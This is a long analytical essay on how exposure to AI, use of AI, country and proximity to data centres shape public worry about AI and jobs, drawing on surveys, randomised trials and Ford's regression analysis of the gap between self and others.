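Gallup's older polls show that workers with degrees grew more worried about their jobs when chatbots arrived. In 2021, 8% of them feared that technology would make their job obsolete, compared with about 24% of workers without degrees. By 2023, the share had risen to 20% among graduates but had hardly changed among the rest (Editor & Publisher's *More US workers fear technology making their jobs obsolete*). In August 2026, it was 29% for graduates and 25% for the rest.

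ChatGPT came out in late 2022, between the first two of those polls. Earlier machines had mostly threatened routine work, but ChatGPT could do tasks such as writing press releases. Worry then rose among people whose work was newly exposed and stayed much the same among others. A lasting difference in temperament between graduates and non-graduates can't explain this change, since it would have existed in 2021 too. News coverage might explain it, if graduates read more about AI, but the timing is still some of the better evidence that exposure raises worry.

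One reason the effect isn't larger may be that exposed workers often have more to fall back on. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of how researchers measure exposure, describes a study that combined exposure with workers' capacity to adapt. Highly exposed occupations tended to employ skilled people with savings and good professional networks. A consultant whose job AI can do may expect to find another one, and so has less reason to worry than an equally exposed clerk with no savings.

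Exposure might also affect what people want governments to do. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reviews research on earlier kinds of automation. Most of the studies it cites found that people at greater risk from technology were more supportive of redistribution and unemployment benefits. The results for retraining were weaker and sometimes the opposite.

Experiments have given less support to the idea that risk changes people's politics. Haslberger and colleagues describe one by Gallego and colleagues in which information about technological risks made people more willing to slow technology down, but no more willing to compensate those who lose out. In a series of experiments by Zhang, information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risks but not which policies they wanted. These experiments may understate the effect of real exposure, because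 reading about a risk is much milder than watching a machine do your job.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) examines perceived threat, which differs from exposure because people can be wrong about what AI can do. (Jacobs works at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and DeepMind supported the survey, so the research is independent of Anthropic but not of the AI industry.) His survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India offered workers a guaranteed income, set at various percentages of their salary, to leave their job. Those who thought AI was likely to automate their job would leave for less. The threat may have loosened their attachment to the job, but Jacobs notes that pessimistic people might both settle for less and expect the worst from AI. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were also more likely to believe that the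 political system is "rigged", and this link was stronger among those who valued their work for its purpose, companionship or status than among those who worked mainly for the money. Two people with the same exposure may therefore worry about losing different things.

### Why are daily users calmer?

Anthropic suggests that using AI may give people skills that make them feel safer, or may show them how limited AI is. It also notes that its heaviest users are unusual. Another possibility is that worried people avoid AI in the first place.

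There is some support for the skills explanation. In the Economic Index Survey, 57% of respondents said AI had made their skills more valuable. The figure was higher among people who more often handed whole tasks to Claude, and these people were also more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, their job security and their chances of finding a new job. Non-users may also have good reason to worry. According to HR Dive, Gallup found that laid-off workers used AI less than people still in work, and that this held across ages, levels of education and industries. (It doesn't follow that using AI protects anyone's job. Companies in trouble may both buy fewer AI tools and lay off more staff.)

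If users are calmer because they are skilled with AI, they may become more worried over time. Part of the value of that skill comes from being better with AI than their colleagues, and this advantage will shrink as their colleagues catch up.

Anthropic's evidence counts against the idea that users are calm because they have seen AI's limits. The people who delegate most to Claude are optimistic, but compared with other users, they think it can do more of their work. In the 81,000 interviews, the people AI had slowed down, who had run into its limits most directly, were relatively worried. Seeing AI fail may still reassure some people, particularly experienced ones who know which parts of their job it gets wrong.

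In Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, people with the largest speedups were among the most worried, but in its survey of Claude users, people who delegated the most were the most optimistic. These findings are hard to reconcile. Delegating a task is different from saving time on it, and a person can expect AI to raise her pay next year while fearing that it will eventually replace her. The interviews also recorded only what people happened to mention. Heavy use probably doesn't have one typical emotional effect.

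Temperament probably matters a lot. About 6% of the people in the Public Record used AI every day both at work and at home, and nearly two-thirds of them described themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public. These daily users were less worried than the public about each of the 20 harms on the list. Using a chatbot to draft emails might well change someone's mind about her job, but it would teach her very little about whether terrorists will misuse AI, so people who are relaxed about both were probably fairly relaxed before they started using it.

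The gap in concern between daily users and non-users at work supports the same conclusion. It was 16 points for both job loss and cognitive dependency, the fear that people will lose the ability to think for themselves. If job skills were the main reason users worry less, we would expect a wider gap for job loss.

In the Economic Index Survey, Anthropic tried to account for enthusiasm by adjusting for how long people had used Claude. People who delegated heavily to Claude remained more optimistic. But how long someone has used Claude is a poor measure of enthusiasm, since a worried programmer may have signed up early because her boss told her to.

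The heaviest users are also disproportionately men. PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* reports that men tend to see AI as less risky, based on a survey of 3,049 Americans and Canadians. Gender probably explains little of the gap in worry about jobs, though, because Reuters/Ipsos found that men and women were about equally worried about them.

Some people also appear to avoid AI because they dislike or distrust it. In a February 2026 Gallup poll of 3,717 workers, many of those who didn't use AI said they preferred to work without it, objected to it on ethical grounds or worried about data privacy (Carrier Management, 2026). People who object to AI may well expect it to do harm, including to jobs. If so, their worry keeps them from using AI, and not using it does little to explain their worry.

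### What happens when researchers hand out the tools?

A randomised trial, in which researchers assign access to an AI tool by lottery, can separate these explanations. At least two trials have measured how access affects worry.

In early 2023, for *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. After the first task, half signed up for ChatGPT and learned how to use it. The other half signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had similar setup work. Most of the ChatGPT group used it on the second task. That group finished about 40% faster than the other and produced better work.

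Participants' concern about what AI would do to their occupation rose, and so did their excitement. Both effects had disappeared two weeks later and had not returned after two months.

The follow-up was a weak test of whether using AI has a lasting effect on worry, because many people in the other group had started using ChatGPT by then. After two months, 42% of those who had received it in the experiment had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the rest, a difference of 15 points. Even if using AI made people 16 points less likely to worry, which would explain the whole gap in the Public Record, the average difference between the two groups would be only 2.4 points (15% of 16), far too small for a trial of this size to detect.

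Haslberger and colleagues ran a trial in Britain in July 2023, with 1,041 adults who broadly resembled the working-age population and had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged two opposing arguments and answered questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

People in the ChatGPT group did not think their own jobs were at greater risk. They viewed AI more favourably, were less likely to call it a threat to humanity and were less in favour of government limits on its use. They also became more supportive of social policies to help people in difficulty. The researchers think that using AI made them expect to gain personally while others lost out.

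This trial is the best evidence that using AI can make people feel better about it, whatever their temperament. But people who feel better about AI don't necessarily feel safer at work, and the trial's main result on job risk was only that people didn't see more of it. The survey typically took 28 minutes, so it can't show how someone feels after a year of working with AI. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* adds that few workplaces had adopted such tools in mid-2023, and that people may see more risk to their own jobs as companies use AI more widely.

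A longer trial is feasible. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes one in which Microsoft and 66 large companies gave half of 7,137 workers access to the Copilot assistant for six months. The trial measured how access changed working habits, such as the time spent on email and meetings. Adding a few questions about job worry at the start and end would have taken little effort, and with that many people the researchers could have checked whether access affected worry differently among workers in exposed and unexposed jobs.

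Researchers can't randomly assign people to occupations, so they need another way to measure how exposure to AI affects worry. A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, could compare workers in jobs that AI becomes able to do with workers in jobs it still can't. It would compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones, so people who have always worried a lot would not distort the result. Other changes might still affect the answers. For example, a company may announce redundancies the same month it brings in AI. Anthropic plans to repeat the Public Record regularly, and could create a panel by questioning some of the same people again.

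Trials that give only some workers access to AI are getting harder to run. Even in Microsoft's trial, workers without Copilot could use ChatGPT, and far more people use AI now. Researchers may instead have to offer training or better tools and measure how using AI more affects people who already use it. Workers who refuse to use AI would be the least likely to sign up, though their worry most needs explaining.

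## Why do people expect AI to affect others more than themselves?

Many workers expect AI to transform other people's jobs but not their own. Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, analysed a survey that Pew Research Center ran in December 2022. Of about 5,100 American workers, 71% expected AI in the workplace to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, but only 40% expected a major impact on themselves. (George Ford is an economist at the Phoenix Center, a think tank in Washington.)

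The same gap appears when researchers ask about worry. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that researches and teaches decision-making, asked 403 people recruited online how concerned they were about AI's effects on society and on their own lives (Travis M., *What concerns people about AI?*). High concern was reported by 55% for society and 35% for their own lives. Comparing each person's two answers showed that 43% were more concerned about society, 54% were equally concerned about both, and only 2.4%, or about ten people, were more concerned about themselves.

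Other polls have also found gaps between how people expect AI to affect themselves and how they expect it to affect others. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presents Pew's own results from the survey Ford used, including a question about harm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers jobs, and Balara (2026) reports on a Fox News poll of voters.

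| Survey | What people said | About others | About themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, December 2022, workers (Ford) | AI at work will have a major impact | 71% | 40% |
| Pew, December 2022, all adults (Rainie and colleagues) | AI at work will hurt more than it helps | 32% | 15% |
| Clearer Thinking, October 2025 (Travis M.) | They are highly concerned about AI's effects | 55% | 35% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | AI will reduce job opportunities; they worry it may make their own job obsolete | 70% | 30% of workers |
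| Fox News, April 2026 (Balara) | AI mostly hurts US job creation; it mostly hurts their own personal life | 56% | 30% |

The last two rows compare different questions, so the size of those gaps means little. In the second row, uncertainty could account for part of the gap, since 38% of adults weren't sure how AI would affect them personally and 22% weren't sure about workers generally. But if we leave out everyone who was unsure, the figures are 42% for workers generally and 25% for themselves, so uncertainty doesn't explain the whole gap.

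### Does the gap show that people are wrong?

People could expect AI to affect others more than themselves even if nobody was mistaken. Suppose AI is going to transform 40 of every 100 jobs, and every worker knows whether hers is one of them. All 100 could reasonably say that AI will have a major impact on workers generally, but only 40 would expect a major impact on themselves.

Some people are less exposed than average. About four in ten adults in the Pew survey weren't working, and a retired teacher is right to think that AI in the workplace won't affect her much. Ford left out people who weren't working, but older workers are also less exposed because they will retire sooner. Among workers with the same expectations for others, those aged 65 and over were about 20 percentage points less likely than those under 30 to expect a major impact on themselves. Expectations also vary sensibly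 with the kind of work people do. In the four-country survey by Jacobs, 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

Worry about society also covers more harms than worry about oneself. The harms that most concerned people in the Clearer Thinking study were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Someone who never falls for a fake video can still fear what fake videos will do to elections. People who are very worried about their own future will usually worry about their society too, which may be why so few were more concerned about themselves than about society.

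Psychologists have had similar trouble proving that people are too optimistic about illness or accidents. A few heavy smokers can raise the average risk of lung cancer so far that most people's risk really is below average. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, ran five studies designed to remove statistical artefacts of this general kind, and found no sign that people were unrealistically optimistic about themselves. To show that someone is too optimistic in absolute terms, researchers need an objective standard, such as the real odds of winning a lottery (*Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members*). No such standard exists yet for AI's effect on a particular person's job.

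A different survey question could at least show whether people's answers are consistent as a group. Researchers could ask a representative sample of workers for the percentage chance that AI will replace their own job by 2036, and for the share of all jobs it will replace by then. If both sets of answers were accurate, their averages would match. If the averages were 15% for workers' own jobs and 40% for all jobs, at least one set would be wrong. But workers might be too pessimistic about other people's jobs rather than too optimistic about their own.

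### Ford's three predictions

Ford accepts that the gap alone doesn't prove bias. He asks instead whether it is smaller among people who use AI heavily, and what that would reveal about its cause. His model, with simpler labels than his own, is:

personal = *a* + *b* × societal + *c* × heavy + *d* × (societal × heavy) + controls + error

"Personal" is 1 if a worker expects a major impact on herself and 0 if she doesn't. "Societal" is 1 if she expects a major impact on workers generally, and "heavy" is 1 if she is a heavy AI user. The controls are traits such as industry, age, income and education. Ford also gave some light users more weight than others so that the two groups matched on these traits.

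The translation rate is how much more likely people are to expect AI to have a major effect on them if they expect it to have one on workers in general. It is *b* for light users, because the terms containing "heavy" are zero, and *b* + *d* for heavy users. The sign of *d* therefore shows whether heavy users connect the two expectations more or less closely than light users do.

Ford considers three explanations for the gap, each with a different prediction about *d*. One is salience, which is how vividly and easily something comes to mind. The news is full of predictions about workers in general, but most people have never seen AI do their own tasks. Heavy users have seen what AI can do, so the threat to their own jobs should feel more real. If salience explains the gap, their translation rate should be higher, and *d* should be positive.

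Motivated reasoning predicts the opposite. A heavy user has seen AI make silly mistakes and can use them to reassure herself that it could never do her job. In that case, *d* should be negative. Motivated reasoning may also affect people who profit from AI.

The gap could also be a habit of mind that experience doesn't change, which would make *d* zero. Ford bases this possibility on two older ideas. The psychologist Neil Weinstein (1980) asked college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 life events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Weinstein called this unrealistic optimism.

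The other idea is the third-person effect, sociologist W. Phillips Davison's (1983) term for people's tendency to think that the media influence others more than themselves. Davison told a story from the Second World War in which Japanese planes dropped leaflets urging Black American soldiers not to risk their lives in a white man's war. The army withdrew the unit the next day, apparently because its white officers assumed that the soldiers would believe the leaflets, although there was no evidence that the leaflets had influenced them. The third-person effect doesn't fit AI and jobs well, because AI can replace workers without persuading them of anything.

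It's also doubtful that unrealistic optimism predicts no difference between heavy and light users. *Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease* describes such beliefs as stable, because people pay attention to information that confirms them. But *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* says the same person can be too optimistic about some events and pessimistic about others, and argues against treating unrealistic optimism as a personality trait. In a 1987 study, Weinstein found that people were less optimistic about hazards they had personally experienced. If experience of AI works the same way, Weinstein's theory would also predict a positive *d*, and Ford's test couldn't distinguish unrealistic optimism from salience.

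### What the result means for 100 workers

Ford found that *b* was 0.400 and *d* was 0.103, so the translation rate was about 0.40 for light users and 0.50 for heavy users. The table shows how many people out of 100 in each group would expect a major impact on themselves, according to his model.

| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a major impact on workers generally | 49 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
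| Don't expect a major impact on workers generally | 9 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Difference (the translation rate) | 40 points | 50 points |

(Ford's text at one point gives 0.49 and 0.59 as the translation rates, but these are the shares in the top row.)

The ten-point difference between light and heavy users is unlikely to be due to chance, but by the usual statistical standard it could be anywhere from about 4 to 17 points. The difference hardly changed when Ford allowed the translation rate to vary with age, industry and every other trait in the model.

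In Ford's figures, 41 of every 100 heavy AI users who expected a major impact on workers generally didn't expect one on themselves. Among light users, it was 51 of every 100. Ford concludes that experience of AI makes the risk feel personal, and he thinks the gap persists because most workers lack that experience. He describes people who already expect AI to change their own work as "the rest of the workforce, just a bit early". But most of the gap remains even among heavy users.

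### Who counted as a heavy user?

Ford counted people as heavy users if they answered "several times a day" or "almost constantly" to the question "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" (Pew Research Center, *Survey question wording and topline*, 2023). Ford describes these users as people with hands-on experience who have watched AI tools "stumble, hallucinate, fall short of their billing", but the survey had no questions about anything like that.

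People giving those answers could easily have been thinking of spam filters and music recommendations. Pew had described AI to respondents as something designed to learn human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. ChatGPT had come out only about two weeks earlier, so very few people could have been using it heavily at work.

People also can't report encounters with AI that they don't notice. In the same survey, Pew tested whether people could recognise six everyday uses of AI, including fitness trackers and spam filters. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports that 44% of those who got all six right said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, compared with 12% of those who got two or fewer right. Two people who wear the same fitness tracker all day could therefore report different amounts of contact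 with AI if only one of them knows that the tracker uses it.

Ford's result may therefore apply to people who notice AI rather than people who use it. That would still fit a weak salience explanation, since someone who sees AI everywhere may find it easier to imagine it in her own job. But the result can't show what happens to people's expectations after months of working with AI.

### Could heavy users simply have more exposed jobs?

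People who encounter AI often may also have jobs that AI is more likely to change. If so, they would be right to expect a bigger impact on themselves, and salience would not explain that expectation. Ford controlled for industry, but his 11 broad categories group a hospital's medical secretaries with its porters.

He replies that heavy users work in every sector, and most are outside technology and professional services. He also argues that more exposed jobs should raise personal expectations among all heavy users, including those who don't expect a major impact on workers generally. But among people who don't expect that impact, heavy and light users gave almost identical answers.

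The second reply isn't convincing. Imagine a translator and a roofer who both think AI is mostly hype. Neither expects it to affect workers much, so neither expects it to affect her own job. If both instead thought AI would transform the economy, the translator would expect a major impact on herself and the roofer probably wouldn't. Having an exposed job changes how much people expect AI to affect them only if they think AI is a big deal, which is the pattern Ford found.

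Ford acknowledges that exposure could produce this pattern if it multiplied the effect of people's societal expectations, and that his data can't separate this explanation from salience. He treats the multiplying effect as a special assumption, but it seems the most natural way for exposure to work. He also found that information technology workers were about 16 points more likely than hospitality workers to expect a major impact on themselves, even with the same expectations for others, which suggests that people do consider what their job involves.

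No one assigned workers to use AI heavily, so, as Ford says, those who already connect AI with their own job may use it more because they see that connection.

### A major impact can be good news

Dana, the engineer who is delighted that AI will transform office work, would have told Pew that she expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally and on herself. Ford would count these answers as societal and personal "concern", though Dana isn't worried about her own job.

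Many people in the survey must have been like her. Rainie and colleagues report that 28% of all adults expected AI to have a major impact on them, but only 15% expected it to hurt them more than it helped. So at least 13% of adults, nearly half of those who expected a major impact, didn't expect it to be mainly harmful. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a similar mix of views among more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries. About a third saw generative AI as a job opportunity, a third as a threat and a third as both.

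Researchers can avoid confusing the size of AI's expected impact with its direction by asking about each separately. In *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment*, Barrera Jimenez, Arroyo Barriguete and colleagues (2025) distinguish between expecting AI to affect one's own job less than other people's and expecting it to affect one's own job more positively.

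This distinction also helps reconcile Ford's result with the finding that daily users worry less about job loss. People who use AI every day may be more likely to expect it to change their work, but less likely to mind. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public employees in several countries, found that 75% of AI users were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with under 40% of non-users. Non-users were also slightly more concerned about job security.

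### Do newer data repeat the result?

Ford's data are nearly four years old, and expectations for workers in general have changed since then. Pew Research Center found that the share of people expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs has risen since 2024 in every age group, most of all among those under 30.

If the gap closes as people gain experience, it should be shrinking by now, but Quinnipiac's polls don't clearly show this. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of workers worried about their own job rose from 21% to 30%. The gap widened from 35 to 40 points, although personal worry grew proportionally faster.

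One comparison in the March poll resembles Ford's result. White-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to expect fewer jobs (71% and 73%), but white-collar workers were more worried about their own jobs (32% compared with 22%). White-collar workers were also much more likely to use AI at work (49% compared with 18%).

Other comparisons in the same poll don't show more worry among groups that use AI more. Half of workers with a four-year degree used AI at work, compared with 22% of those without one, but 30% of each group worried about their own job. In households earning over $200,000, 62% of workers used AI at work but only 21% were worried, the lowest share of any income group. The white-collar result may therefore have more to do with the kind of work people do than with whether they use AI. All these comparisons are rough because the poll included only 800 workers.

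An experiment in *The Journal of Politics* gives weak evidence against salience as an explanation. Participants read that experts expected machines to replace workers in many professions, and each group saw a different date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that only the forecast for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss, although a nearer threat should feel more vivid. Participants may have found the nearer dates harder to believe, and, as in the earlier experiments on automation, they only read about the threat.

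A representative Polish survey, described in Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me*, gives some support to the idea that this is a fixed habit of mind. Respondents thought AI posed more risk to people more remote from them, and the most to "a person in the world". Age, education and professional status made no significant difference to how people compared their own risk with others'. Professional status should have mattered if people were simply judging how exposed their jobs were.

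However, the gap reverses in some countries. Jacobs found that workers in Britain and the United States saw AI as worse for society than for themselves, while those in Denmark and especially India saw it as worse for themselves. Indian workers who used AI in their jobs were more likely than others to expect it to automate their own work, as Ford would predict, but they saw less threat to society.

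The reversal may partly result from differences between the questions. Jacobs's measure of personal threat included the chance that AI would significantly change a person's job, which an optimist might welcome, while his measure of societal threat covered the economy and politics as well as jobs. His Indian respondents were also mostly urban graduates in white-collar work, who may be more exposed to AI than the average Indian worker. But if the reversal persists when the personal and societal questions match, a universal habit of thinking that bad things happen to other people can't fully explain the gap.

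## Do the countries and communities most affected worry most?

The contrast Jacobs found between Indian and American workers is part of a wider difference between countries. Americans expect AI to change a great deal, and many dislike the prospect. South-East Asians expect at least as much change but are mostly hopeful about it.

In 2025 the polling company Ipsos found that more than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Stanford HAI cites this figure in ranking South-East Asian countries among the world's most optimistic about AI, though people can expect profound change without welcoming it. Ipsos's 2026 survey is better evidence of optimism, at least in Malaysia. Malay Mail (2026) reports that 70% of Malaysian respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks,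 and 82% said AI tools had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 62% worldwide. They were less confident that AI would improve the job market.

Pew Research Center surveyed 37 countries between February and June. In 34 of them, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years than to increase it (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). The United States was the third most pessimistic, with 71% expecting fewer jobs (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026). The median across the 37 countries was 46%.

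The countries rank very differently on other survey questions. The table adds Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, summarised by IT-Online; a poll of 61 countries by Gallup International (unrelated to the American company Gallup), covered in The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (2026); and a survey of internet users in S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026). Gallup International's score is the percentage who are worried minus the percentage who aren't.

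| Survey | What it measured | More negative | Less negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2026 | Expect fewer jobs in their country | South Korea and Australia (76%), United States (71%) | Nigeria (26%) |
| Pew, 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece (about half) | South Korea (16%) |
| Gallup International, 2025–26 | Worry that AI could replace their own job | Philippines (+61), Indonesia (+36) | Japan (−23), Australia (−21) |
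| S&P Global, 2026 | Think AI might replace their own job | South Korea and India (two-thirds) | China and United States (about half) |

South Koreans are among the most likely people in the world to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Yet Pew Research Center found in 2025 that only 16% of them were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Perhaps the prospect of fewer jobs is less worrying there because the working-age population is shrinking.

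Australians are pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in general but fairly unworried about their own. In Indonesia, which Stanford HAI counts among the countries optimistic about AI, far more people are worried about their own job than are not.

Even a poll's basic conclusion can depend on its wording. Less than a week after Pew published its 37-country survey, Gallup published its own survey of 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of them. In Pew's survey, Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. Pew let people say they were equally excited and concerned, and a median of 41% did. Some of them presumably feel positive about AI on the whole, which Pew's question could not record.

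### Exposure, income and safety nets

Rich countries have more office work, which is the kind chatbots do best. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund estimated that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging ones and 26% in low-income countries. If people judge their own economies roughly correctly, Australians should be more pessimistic about jobs than Nigerians, and Pew found that they were.

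But part of that gap reflects uncertainty. Across Pew's 37 countries, a median of 25% weren't sure what AI would do to jobs, and in Thailand and the Philippines "not sure" was a more common answer than "fewer jobs". Among people who did give an opinion, about two-thirds in a typical country expected fewer jobs (this is approximate, because medians can come from different countries and need not add up to 100%). TechSpot notes that in many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because fewer of them were unsure.

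Exposure explains people's worry about their own jobs much less well. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports that this worry was highest in emerging economies and lowest in northern Europe, the opposite of what the International Monetary Fund's estimates would suggest. The Philippines is a partial exception, since well over a million Filipinos work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs that AI can increasingly do.

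Safety nets are a plausible reason for the reversal. A Dane who loses her job to AI gets unemployment benefit and help with retraining. A call-centre worker in Manila may have several relatives living on her wages and very little to fall back on, so she may have much more reason to fear losing her job even if the two are equally likely to lose theirs. The only evidence for this explanation is that the differences between countries roughly fit it, and northern Europe differs from the Philippines in many other ways.

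National scores for job worry can also depend on a small share of respondents. In Pakistan, 13% of Gallup International's respondents were worried about their job and 10% weren't. About half of the sample did no paid work, and another quarter couldn't or wouldn't answer.

Income alone can't explain how worried people are about AI, because attitudes differ among rich countries. A YouGov survey of nine rich countries found that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more negative about AI than Western Europeans. In a 15-country poll covered by GZERO Media (2026), people in the United States and Canada were also the most negative about whether AI would make society better.

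### Growth, trust and the news

People whose families got richer as new technology arrived may expect AI to continue the trend. That would fit attitudes in Malaysia and Indonesia. But South Korea went from poverty to wealth within a lifetime, and its people are as pessimistic about jobs as those in any other country Pew surveyed. The Philippine economy has also grown quickly, and Filipinos are extremely worried about their jobs. Growth may make people more enthusiastic about AI without making them feel secure at work.

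General concern about AI tracks trust in government more closely. In the Ipsos data, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. In Pew's 2025 survey, 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 22% of Greeks. About half of Greeks were mainly concerned about the technology.

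Trust may reduce worry, since a danger is less frightening if someone competent is dealing with it. Or optimism could lead to trust, since people who already like AI have less reason to demand much from its regulators. Even widespread trust doesn't always keep worry from growing. About 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, yet Stanford HAI reports that nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, more than anywhere else Ipsos surveyed.

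News coverage could also affect how much people worry. Pew found that people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect job losses, and awareness is higher in rich countries. English-speaking countries share films, newspapers and social media, which might explain why they are more pessimistic about AI than other countries with similar incomes. But they also tend to have weaker job protection than Western Europe, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

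Whether a country builds AI doesn't predict how its people feel about it. The United States and China train nearly all of the most capable models, and about half of internet users in each country think AI might replace their job. But Ipsos found China the most enthusiastic country about AI in its region, while Americans are among the most negative in the world.

### Who answers, and how

Some of the difference between countries comes from how the surveys were conducted. Ipsos surveys people online and warns that its respondents in countries such as Indonesia and India are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Pew Research Center (2025) used nationally representative samples, interviewing people by phone in most rich countries and face to face in most poorer ones. Face-to-face interviews reach villagers without internet access but may also encourage politeness towards the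 interviewer.

An online sample full of urban graduates could make a poorer country look more pessimistic about jobs than it is, because richer and better-educated people more often expected job losses in the middle-income countries Pew surveyed. The same sample might also exaggerate enthusiasm for chatbots.

People in some countries also agree more readily with whatever statement they are given. In Ipsos's surveys, agreement with statements about AI is very high in Indonesia and China on many of them and low in Japan on nearly all. Japanese respondents appear unenthusiastic about AI in Ipsos's data and unworried in Gallup International's, which seems to reflect a reluctance to feel strongly about AI more than a view of it.

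Everyone in Anthropic's 81,000 interviews had used Claude and so knew something about AI. Even among these users, people in South America, Africa and much of Asia spoke more favourably about AI than people in North America and Western Europe, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain optimism in poorer countries. But the interviews cover only users, and a Claude user in Lagos is probably less typical of her city than one in Seattle. The Lagos user may be a programmer who earns more because of AI, in a city where most people have never paid for it.

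Fears about AI also vary by place. When Milieu Insight (2026) surveyed 3,000 workers in six South-East Asian countries, 53% chose over-dependence on AI as a concern, ahead of privacy (40%) and job loss (34%). Job loss came first in Anthropic's survey of Americans, although the two surveys offered different lists of harms.

### Living beside a data centre

Country is a very crude measure of place. Few people are physically closer to AI than those who live next to a data centre, a warehouse of computers that train or run AI models. They mostly complain about the building, which can use as much electricity as a city and may need water for cooling. Its fans and generators hum through the night, and it takes up land that could have been used for farms or houses.

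Americans have turned against having data centres nearby. In September 2025 the news site Heatmap found that 44% would welcome one near them, only slightly more than would oppose it. In a Gallup poll in March 2026, about seven in ten opposed building an AI data centre in their area, making it less popular than a nuclear power station. Gallup's question mentioned AI, which may account for some of the difference between the two polls.

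Respondents to these polls were imagining a data centre, so the results don't show whether people who already live beside one are more opposed than people ten miles away. Good evidence on that is scarce. Research on wind turbines suggests that imagined reactions may be a poor guide to real ones. Hoen and colleagues (2019) surveyed Americans living within five miles of a turbine and found that only 8% had a negative attitude towards it. The share rose to about a quarter among those within half a mile, but most of these closest neighbours still weren't hostile. People who thought the planning process had been fair were more positive. Data centres could provoke more hostility, since turbine owners often pay rent to local farmers.

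Distance from a data centre is also the wrong measure of who is affected by higher electricity bills, one of the main complaints. The independent monitor of PJM, the electricity market that serves some 65 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, estimated that demand from data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough power for 2025–26. Households across the region share that cost, so someone 200 miles from the nearest data centre can have a higher bill, even though the noise carries only a few streets.

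Opposition to data centers has had considerable success. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks it, counted $98 billion of American projects that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. In August of that year, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large project after residents objected to its use of water and power in a desert. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water, but this didn't resolve the objection to its power use.

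### Neighbours who gain

Data centres benefit some local people much more than others. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that a typical data centre employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction and only about 50 once it opens. An electrician may therefore get a year or more of well-paid work from building one, while her neighbours get almost no benefit from it.

Tax revenue reaches more people. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the world, says it collects about $26 in tax from them for every dollar it spends on services for them. That money keeps other taxes down and helps pay for schools. Yet financial gain does not seem to be enough to win people over. In March 2025 the county's elected board ended the automatic right to build data centres on suitable land and began to require a public hearing for each one.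 Perhaps an additional data centre is worth less to residents when their county already has many.

Elon Musk's company xAI built a huge data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it with gas turbines. The mayor welcomed the tax revenue, which the whole city shares. Residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood nearby that already had heavy industry, objected to the pollution, which most affects the people closest to the turbines.

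People can oppose a data centre without worrying about AI. A woman kept awake by cooling fans might use ChatGPT to draft her complaint to the council, and would object just as much if the building stored photos. Others oppose data centres because they fear AI itself, and a planning meeting is one of the few places where an ordinary person can vote against it or at least protest. A poll that asks only about the building doesn't separate these two groups.

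### Workers who label the data

AI companies also depend on people who label examples, rate answers and read disturbing material so that models learn to avoid it. These workers help build AI but share little of the profit, so studying them could help separate how building AI affects concern from how profiting from it does. At a company like Anthropic, the two nearly always go together.

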